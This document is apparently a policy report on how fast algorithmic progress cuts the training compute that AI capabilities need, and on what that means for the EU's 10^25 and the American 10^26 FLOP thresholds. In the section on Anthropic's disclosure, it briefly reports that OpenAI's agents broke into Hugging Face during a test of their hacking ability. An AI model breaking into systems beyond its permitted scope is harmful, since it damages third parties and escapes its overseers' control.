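Taking all the evidence together, Scher estimated that the compute needed falls 20x a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 200x. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with around 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. His critic predicted 3 × 10^23, a fall of nearly 13x. A fair test of these predictions would have to use the 2025 version of the index, since its mix of benchmarks changes over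 time.

### Epoch AI's guess for 2026

In his 2026 essay, Ho reviewed this work and put the rate at around 10x a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x. This is a rough judgement rather than a new measurement. Unlike the studies he drew on, the estimate is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training.

The evidence is thinnest for post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. Ho lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought a one-off gain of roughly 10x on science and mathematics benchmarks. The only annual figure he found was 3x, from Anthropic's safety policy, which describes it as informal and gives no reasoning. If pre-training and post-training each improved 3x a year and the gains multiplied, the total would be 9x a year, close to Ho's guess.

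Other evidence points to lower rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, quotes a guess of about 4x a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It also cites a study of the prices companies charge for using their models, which put efficiency gains at around 3x a year. That figure allows for cheaper hardware and covers only open models, where competition should keep profit margins from distorting the trend. But prices reflect the cost of running a model rather than training it, and Scher treats them as only a small reason to lower his estimate.

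### What the rates imply after three years

The table converts the main estimates to one scale. Its last column applies the formula C0 / g^t to a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals except where marked.

| Estimate | Basis | Fall per year | Range per year | Halving time | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | None given | 16 months | 2.1 × 10^25 |
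| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | 2.5x | 1.4x–8x | 9 months | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language-model loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x | 8.4 months | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6x | 1x–50x | 4.6 months | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, median | Record-setting models, 2023–2025 | 16x | None given | 3 months | 2.4 × 10^22 |
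| MIRI, weighted average | The same models | 60x | None given | 2 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

At the commonly quoted rate of 3x, the compute needed would fall to the 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP of the earlier example, a little under a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4. At 6x it would fall to 4.6 × 10^23, slightly less than Gopher or Chinchilla used. At 16x it would fall to 2.4 × 10^22, well below the 10^23 that the European Commission uses as its indicator of a general-purpose model. At Heim and Koessler's chip-rental prices, these three training runs would cost about $2.6 million, $320,000 and $17,000.

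The $17,000 figure deserves little confidence. It assumes a saving of about 4,000-fold in three years, but MIRI's longest line covers only about two and a half years, and every line from level 30 upwards covers less than nine months. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues had a similar problem over a longer period. Their rate implied a total saving of 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, but they did not see a saving of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They warned that their work gave no compelling evidence that developers could train extremely small models to match much larger ones.

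There is also a technical reason to expect smaller savings as training runs get smaller. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compared older and newer designs in small experiments. For performance that takes a newer design about 10^15 FLOP, the innovations tested together reduced the compute needed roughly 8-fold. The saving grew quickly with scale, and extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a reduction of more than 20,000-fold, although the experiments stopped at about 10^18. If this pattern holds, some of the savings seen at 10^26 FLOP would shrink or disappear at 10^22, and the formula would overstate how far the compute requirement can fall. The study also attributes 72 per cent of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to a single change of architecture. Progress that comes in jumps like this could be well above or below the average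 rate for several years.

Uncertainty about the rate also compounds. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development, cites a range of 3x to 60x a year. The two ends of that range differ 20-fold after one year and 8,000-fold after three. Projecting one year ahead is more manageable. On Epoch AI's interval, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP now would need between 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 a year from now. At every central estimate in the table from 2022 onwards, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP, the Californian threshold, would need only 10^25, the European threshold, within about two and a half years.

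## Why do the estimates differ, and who gets the gains?

The published rates differ mostly because researchers measured different things under the same name. Some measured how little compute a later developer needs to match an old model, and others how much better a new model is for the same compute. They also used different tests, and most counted better training data as better algorithms. More fundamentally, how much compute a new method saves can depend on the size of the training run, in which case no single rate holds for every developer. The evidence so far suggests that changes in model design have helped large developers far more than small ones, while better data and distillation have helped small developers as well.

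### Catching up and moving ahead

Catch-up progress reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, whereas frontier progress lets the largest training runs produce models that can do things no earlier model could. Distillation can bring large catch-up gains without advancing the frontier. Suppose the best model in the world took 10^25 FLOP to train. Another developer can train a smaller model on its outputs and come close to it with a fraction of the compute. But as Anson Ho points out in his essay for Epoch AI, distillation doesn't let anyone use 10^25 FLOP to produce a better model than that one.

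The slowest and fastest figures for language models differ partly because they measure different things, so they could both be right. Scher's rate in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* covers only record-setting models, while the 2.7x that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024 covers all the models they studied and leaves out post-training.

Catch-up figures also include differences between companies. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and it performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, over a year. Ho mentions this case as a warning, and most of the gap presumably reflects differences in how the two companies work rather than discoveries made in that month.

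Comparing models at the same compute avoids some of this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Ho calculates that this is a gain of 2x to 5x a year. But when Ho and colleagues tried the same approach on their combined scale of 38 benchmarks, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year. By their estimate of how much compute adds to ability, that is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.8 to about 14,000 each year.

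### The choice of test

Erdil and Besiroglu show that the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the accuracy target. The compute needed for an image classifier whose first guess is right 60 per cent of the time halves every 7.7 months, a fall of about 2.9x a year. At 80 per cent, it halves every 6.7 months. At 88 per cent, close to the best models of the time, it halves every 0.67 months, which would be a fall of about 250,000x a year.

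Prediction loss doesn't have this problem to the same degree, because it falls smoothly and can be measured for every language model. But it misses most of what post-training adds. Combined benchmarks pick up more of that, which may be one reason they gave an estimate of 6x a year, compared with 2.7x from loss. The two studies also cover different years, so the choice of test is only part of the explanation.

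### Better data counted as better algorithms

Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024. At 10x a year, methods should have become a million times more efficient. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with the models' designs, which don't look that different. He partly explains this by arguing, following Beren Millidge, that much of the progress came from data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, accepts that new architectures and training algorithms have begun to contribute more, but thinks most of the earlier progress came from data. Developers moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about.

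Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published model recipe and one public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for the same score 12-fold, and switching recipes over the same period cut it 3.7-fold.

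Together, the two changes improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is much slower than the usual estimate of 3x a year. Patel and Han expected a low figure because some improvements help only in larger models and because they left out synthetic text and better ways of splitting text into tokens. They also warn against concluding that the recipes hardly mattered. Many of the changes kept very large training runs from breaking down, and a test at 10^19 FLOP doesn't measure that benefit.

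Distillation inflates the measured rate in another way. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of Google's BERT model and took 3 per cent of the compute to train. That is a more than 30-fold reduction, but only if the compute used to train BERT is left out. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation. Distillation can't explain all the measured progress in training, though. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

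Developers also choose data with particular tests in mind, and a rate measured on those tests will then be too high for everything else. Patel and Han's experiment gives a small example of how much the match between data and test can matter. The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary proceedings, did worse than an older collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Patel and Han suspect that patents and code do little for multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The order might well have been reversed on a programming test. Ho thinks correcting for training towards benchmarks should lower the estimates only slightly, because models carry some of their skill over to other tasks. That is reasonable for general ability, but less so for a specialised skill that worries a regulator and that the benchmarks don't cover.

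### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Most published rates come from models that developers happened to build, and nobody held the methods fixed while varying the compute. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes how this can bias the estimates. If developers with unusually good methods for their time tended to use less training text than others, a statistical fit would underestimate the effect of extra text and attribute too much of the improvement to the passing of time. The fitted exponent for text is about 0.04, which looks too low compared with controlled experiments. Correcting for this bias gives Whitfill's ninefold slower growth.

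Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by running controlled experiments. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and varied one component at a time to see how much compute it needed to reach the same loss. The components were:

- the activation function, which shapes each artificial neuron's output
- the method of tracking word order
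- the normalisation that keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range
- the schedule for how fast the model learns
- the optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts the parameters.

Most of these changes cut the compute needed by less than 2x. Together with the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, they cut it by 7.9x. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7x, so the improvements overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenisation brings the total to about 76x, far below the 22,000x implied by the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues.

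Much of the missing saving appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the size of the models, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They fitted one curve to each type of network:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Here 1.9 is the assumed loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The transformer's loss falls faster, so its advantage keeps growing. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the saving by about 2.4. The saving rose from 7.9x to 29x between two levels of loss, and would be about 77x at the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared. Removing the transformer's later refinements barely changed its exponent, so those refinements seem to help about equally at every size.

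The other gain that grows with compute comes from the Chinchilla method of dividing compute between model size and training text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published scaling laws rather than new training runs. It is small at 10^20 FLOP but reaches 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22, which they take as a typical budget for a notable model of 2023. At that budget, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers adds a gain of 352x and everything else 2.6x, for a total of about 3,360x. (An earlier version of the paper gave a figure of more than 20,000x at 10^23 FLOP.) At 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only 20x. Over eleven years, these totals work out to about 2.1x a year at the larger budget and 1.3x at the smaller one.

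Estimates also differ because the rate of improvement depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models in which compute increases but the algorithm stays the same. The models' efficiency improves by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2x when measured against an ordinary transformer.

The estimate depends on a long extrapolation. The final experiments took three days on eight chips, and the 2023 budget is about four orders of magnitude larger than the largest of them. If the gap between the two exponents were up to a quarter larger or smaller than measured, the total saving could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. A better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the difference between the two curves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large scale as conclusively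 shown, which is too strong for an extrapolation this long, though the difference between the curves is clear enough within the tested range.

### Sorting advances by the compute they need

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view using a different method in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They sorted well-known advances into "compute-independent" ones, which help at any scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large runs. From published results, they estimated compute savings of 20x to 50x for the transformer and 7x to 11x for mixture-of-experts designs, both compute-dependent, and less than 2x for each compute-independent advance.

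They then tested several of the smaller advances on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A value below 1x means the change made training less efficient.

| Change tested | Their classification | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
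| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary embeddings (a way to track word order) | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both independent changes, plus a faster attention program | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

This evidence only weakly supports the classification. The two compute-dependent changes stopped hurting performance in the larger model, but they never improved it. The gains from the supposedly independent changes shrank by almost half when combined. The larger model is only about twice the size of the smaller one, and the researchers stopped training after 50,000 steps, whereas a full run of the larger model takes about 600,000. They didn't test mixture-of-experts designs.

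Whether those designs depend on scale matters, because Gundlach and colleagues counted them as a constant 2x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains that grew with scale, one of 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other of 20x at 10^20. Their estimates differ widely, but both suggest that Gundlach and colleagues understated how much of the progress depends on scale. Strictly dividing algorithms into scale-dependent and scale-independent is probably too simple. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes dependence on compute as a matter of degree.

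### What this means for developers below a threshold

Suppose an innovation improves training efficiency by 2x at 10^22 FLOP and 20x at 10^26 FLOP, with the gain rising steadily in between. An official who knows only the average might apply 6.3x to everyone.

| Size of run | True gain | Old-method compute it now equals | Prediction from the 6.3x average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2x | 2 × 10^22 | 6.3 × 10^22 |
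| 10^24 | 6.3x | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 20x | 2 × 10^27 | 6.3 × 10^26 |

The innovation increases the largest run's effective compute from 10,000 to 100,000 times that of the smallest. The average overstates the small developer's gain about threefold. If a similar innovation arrived every year for three years and the gains multiplied, the small developer would gain 8x, while the average would imply a gain of about 250x.

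A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would therefore lose its meaning soonest for well-funded companies just under it. A company training at 5 × 10^25 FLOP gets about 17x from the innovation, so its next model matches an old-method run of 8.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A university group training at 10^22 FLOP is still 5,000 times short of an old-method run at the threshold, even with the innovation. A rate measured on large models is a poor guide to the university group's gains.

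Better data, by contrast, may favor small models. Patel and Han suggest that these models benefit most from careful text selection because they have little room for useless material, while a large model can absorb almost anything. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but became harmful at high enough compute. Anyone can use public text collections, and anyone who can get a stronger model's outputs can use them for distillation. Ho also observes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent design. So a small developer may benefit little from the newest architecture but still quickly match an older model's capabilities.

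It is harder to tell whether post-training improvements favour larger developers. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost never succeeds has few rewards to learn from, and Forethought cites studies in which small models stopped improving much earlier than large ones. This suggests larger gains for larger developers, but Forethought found no study that measures the saving at different amounts of compute. Published benchmark scores can't yet answer the question either. Ho and colleagues wanted to check whether progress depended on scale, but had too few suitable models of different sizes.

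## What do the current thresholds catch, and what do they miss?

By one count, the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered about 33 publicly known models from twelve developers by mid-2025. Only one or two of those models exceeded the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic says the American threshold also misses most of the Claude models the company released in 2026. Nearly all of these figures are outsiders' estimates, because the leading developers seldom publish their training compute.

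### The models above each threshold

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. To find them, its researchers went through recent releases from companies with enough hardware, the top scorers on benchmarks, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33. Nine other developers made the rest, including Mistral in France, ByteDance in China and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The European Commission had spoken of a handful of companies in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*.

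Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* adds that developers announced about two models of this size a month in 2024. The list leaves out fine-tuned versions of models it already includes, so a regulator who counted every release separately would get a higher number.

Only two of the 33 models, xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI labels the Opus 4 figure speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so that model could be on either side of 10^26.

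The largest known training run has hardly grown since Grok 3 in February 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown roughly 5x a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest run would have grown from Grok 3's level to almost 6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. The gap is probably partly because the largest runs have grown much more slowly than the trend, and partly because developers no longer reveal enough for anyone to estimate them.

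### Estimating what developers don't publish

Epoch AI rates nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, fourteen as low-precision and ten as speculative. It calculated most of the nine by putting a published parameter count and amount of training text into the 6ND formula. It estimated GPT-4's compute from the likely hardware and the length of the training run.

When a developer reveals none of this, they work backwards from test scores:

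1. They collect benchmark scores for the model in question and for several models whose compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve that relates score to training compute. They use only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, since the leading closed models probably are too.
3. They read off the compute that matches the model's score on each benchmark, and take the median.

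When the method was tested on models with known training compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. It estimated 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3 model, which used 3.8 × 10^25, and 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, an efficient Chinese model that used 1.0 × 10^24.

The DeepSeek error points to a deeper weakness in inferring compute from capability, which works only while the relation between them stays the same. When a developer finds a better training method, its next model scores higher and appears to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute this way for that reason. It also didn't use the method for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores depend partly on how much computation they use while answering. It still put these models on the list because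 they perform at least as well as earlier ones above 10^25 and their developers have plenty of hardware. So algorithmic progress weakens the threshold and makes it harder for outsiders to tell which models are above it.

A developer's passing remark can be more informative about a model's training compute than statistics. Based on Anthropic's comments that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that runs from just above the lower legal threshold to the higher one. Anthropic also told the academic Ethan Mollick in early 2025 that the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, though later ones would be much bigger, according to a note reprinted by the programmer Simon Willison.

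Errors of this size matter because many models are close to a threshold. Twelve of the 25 models with a numerical estimate are at 2.2 × 10^25 or below, which is within the benchmark method's average error of the 10^25 threshold. Another 22 models are probably under 10^25, but Epoch AI cannot confidently rule them out. Inflection-2.5 is on the list by assumption. Its developer said it used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI entered it at 1.0 × 10^25 because its predecessor had used that much and performed worse.

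In its wider database, Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 30. A speculative estimate of 10^26 therefore covers a range from about 3 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold, to 3 × 10^27.

Reasonable estimates of a model's training compute can differ widely, as they do for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, an estimate based on benchmark scores. A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* put it at 100 to 200 times the compute of a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The first estimate is below the American threshold, and the second is well above it.

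A developer can still comply, since it knows its total compute. But a regulator that suspects a company of not disclosing a model has little outside evidence to check.

### How many models will there be?

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will exceed each threshold up to 2030. It first projects the size of each year's largest training run from hardware spending, computation per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum much as it has been since 2010, samples models from that distribution, and counts those above each threshold.

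If past trends continue, their projection gives about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For the start of 2027, a conservative scenario, in which spending levels off, gives about 10 models, and an aggressive one, in which spending booms and is spread across more developers, gives about 80. These figures cover only "notable" models, such as widely used or record-setting ones, and count a base model and its later versions as one. These restrictions make little difference to counts near the frontier but a large difference at lower thresholds. At least 324 models were above 10^23 FLOP when the researchers wrote, and only 156 of them counted as notable.

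Another group of researchers published a similar extrapolation in 2025. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (90 per cent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). The two forecasts roughly agree. Interpolating smoothly between Epoch AI's figures for 2027 and 2030 gives about 120 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, which is within the other group's 10^26 interval.

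It is too early to judge the forecasts for 2028, but the early evidence fits the forecast for 10^25 better than those for 10^26. Going from 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025 to 165 by the end of 2028 would take about three new models a month, which is plausible given two a month in 2024. The forecasts for 10^26 look high. Epoch AI projected about 10 models by 2026, but its own pages list only Grok 3, Grok 4 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4. There may be others whose developers have said nothing. The forecasts for both thresholds assume that developers keep making their training runs larger, but at least one leading developer says that it mostly did not need to.

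### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its work on scaling safely, said that people outside the company generally overestimate how much compute it uses to train Claude. The Chinese technology news site ITHome reported the next day that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. Some used far less.

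He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms rather than more compute. He expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. He still considers compute an essential input to AI research, but he said the size of a single training run is a poorer guide to the frontier than people had expected, and that a rule based only on the 10^26 threshold could miss some highly capable models.

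"Most" does not rule out that Anthropic has trained at least one model above 10^26, which would be enough to keep it a frontier developer in California. Company-wide duties could then still apply, but duties that apply to each model above the threshold, such as publishing information at its release, would not cover the Claude models below it.

The claim calls for caution because McCandlish gave no total for any model and didn't name the models above or below 10^26. He also didn't explain what the totals include. The answer could change if they leave out reinforcement learning, or the compute that a larger model used to write training text for a smaller one. No outside body has checked the figures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made the same statement on the same day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, but this isn't independent confirmation because both executives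 work for the same company.

Anthropic had reasons both for and against making this disclosure. It supports the company's argument for a lower federal threshold. It also makes the company look good, since McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he acknowledged that he cannot see their data. But he also said that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, and that publishing even this much hurts the company competitively. The claim also fits Epoch AI's estimates for the earlier models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, which are all between 3 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The basic claim is probably true, but it doesn't give regulators a specific figure to use.

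One of McCandlish's examples is harder to assess. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. According to ITHome, McCandlish said the incident fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10^26 threshold. ITHome gives no compute figure for the models involved, and McCandlish had no access to OpenAI's figures, so the example illustrates his concern but is weak evidence of a gap in the law.

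### GPT-5 and the smaller successor

The pattern McCandlish described had already appeared at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first in its series to use less training compute than its predecessor, while doing better at many useful tasks, including programming and search.

Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then made extra post-training unusually productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using them could cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer cuts pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million and keeps post-training spending at $2 million, so the total falls about ninefold, from $202 million to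 $22 million.

OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it chose not to because experiments on large models take more time and compute, good post-training data was scarce, and it faced pressure from competitors. These are inferences from outside the company. Epoch AI is fairly confident that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but it is less sure of the totals. Ho's essay for Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took roughly a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, which would put it at about 10^26, the American threshold. But if GPT-4.5 took only 6.4 × 10^25, as Epoch AI's list has it, GPT-5 must have taken less than that. Nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence which side of the threshold GPT-5 is on.

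GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its compute, according to the same essay. Three times GPT-4's estimated total is about 6 × 10^25, so for most of that period the best models were above the European threshold and below the American one. The largest runs kept growing at about 5x a year, but they did not reliably produce the best models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

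In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4.5 has a lower pre-training loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), as one would expect from a larger pre-training run. But it scores lower on Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's capability index, with 137 against o3's 149. A limit based on pre-training would therefore cover GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that within about a year it would stop being a small part of the total. Epoch also predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the prediction remains unconfirmed. If it was right, the 10^26 threshold may catch OpenAI's newest models, even while it misses many of Anthropic's.

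### DeepSeek-V3, step by step

DeepSeek-V3 is a more clear-cut case, because its developer published enough for anyone to do the calculation. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion parameters active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in early 2025, was made by further post-training the same base model.

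DeepSeek's technical report also gives the chip time, 2.788 million hours on the Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 chip made for the Chinese market. An inspector who had only that figure would proceed like this:

1. Multiply the hours by 3,600 to get about 1.0 × 10^10 chip-seconds.
2. Multiply by the chip's top speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a compact 8-bit format, for which the H100 is rated at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The H800 calculates at the same speed, so the ceiling is 2 × 10^25 FLOP.
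3. Multiply by the share of that speed the chips actually achieved, which is the uncertain part. A common assumption of 40 per cent gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP. To match the 6ND result, the share would have to be about 17 per cent.

Of the three figures, only the ceiling is above 10^25. Chip-hours are a useful check on a developer's claims, but near a threshold an inspector also needs to know the number format and how efficiently the chips ran.

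DeepSeek-V3's 6ND figure is well under 10^25, so the European presumption of systemic risk clearly doesn't apply to it, although the Commission could still designate it. Kimi K2, another Chinese model, also falls below the threshold, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP according to the LessWrong discussion that covered GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below 10^25 too.

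### Could leading models still take 10^27?

Four days before McCandlish's statement, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks criticised the proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs as far too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) compares that threshold with "roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs" for leading frontier models, which is a hundred times higher. The article gives no source or calculation for this figure. The figure is at least ten times the compute that Anthropic says most of its models took, but both statements could be true.

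They may refer to different models. McCandlish said "most", and a company that releases several models a year could train one very large model and many smaller ones. A contributor to *My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong discussion, estimated that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in 2026, took about 10^27 FLOP to train. The estimate assumes 200,000 H100 chips, or the equivalent in Amazon chips, with a combined speed of 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Running at 40 per cent of that speed for three months, they would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. The estimate is based on what a company with that much hardware could do, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

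Reasoning from hardware in this way can easily give too high a figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At the same speed and utilisation, that much computing power could complete a 10^26 run in under a day. But OpenAI also uses its chips to serve about a billion users and to run experiments, so the size of its fleet is a poor guide to the compute used in any one training run. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that GPT-5 took more to develop once experiments are included. If Sacks's figure covers everything that goes into developing a model and McCandlish's covers only the final run, a tenfold gap would not be surprising.

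The figure might also be a loose rounding, since Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 is closer to 10^27 than to 10^26 on the logarithmic scale that people in the field tend to use. Based on public evidence, 10^27 is a reasonable guess for the largest run of 2026, but it doesn't describe the typical leading model well.

### Too wide and too narrow at once

The choice of compute threshold cannot solve the problem on its own, as the comparison of individual models below shows. The scores are from the Artificial Analysis index that Scher used for his estimates.

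| Threshold | Model above it | Model below it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | GPT-4: 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, score 21.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp: 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, score 65.9 |
| 10^26 | Grok 3: 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, score of at least 45 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, score of at least 45 |

In the first pair, the European threshold catches a model from 2023 but misses one from 2025 that scored three times as high. In the second pair, the models were released about a week apart and reached the same level, but the American threshold catches only one.

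Moving the threshold doesn't fix the problem in either pair. A threshold low enough to include DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would also include GPT-4 and every other older model that took more compute, however weak it looks today. Whenever a weaker model took more compute than a stronger one, any threshold that catches the stronger model also catches the weaker one. Each improvement in training methods creates more such pairs.

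## Which computation should count towards the threshold?

The most sensible total counts all computation that helps shape the finished model's parameters, including generating its training data, but excludes the training of other models used in the process. The European Commission asks developers to use roughly this total when comparing a model with the 10^25 FLOP threshold. California's SB 53 is much shorter and doesn't mention several kinds of computation. Neither counts the computation a model uses to reason while answering, although longer reasoning can make the same model more capable. The counting rules matter most for models near a threshold, because they can determine whether the law applies.

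### Why the total used to be simple

Until recently, one pre-training run accounted for almost all of a model's training compute, so counting the rest made little difference. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an expert study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate the fine-tuning compute for Llama 3.1 405B. For examples of about 1,000 tokens, the 6ND formula gives 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP per example. Some 9,000 training steps with a guessed 16,000 examples each bring the total to 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1 per cent of the pre-training run and far less than the usual error in such estimates.

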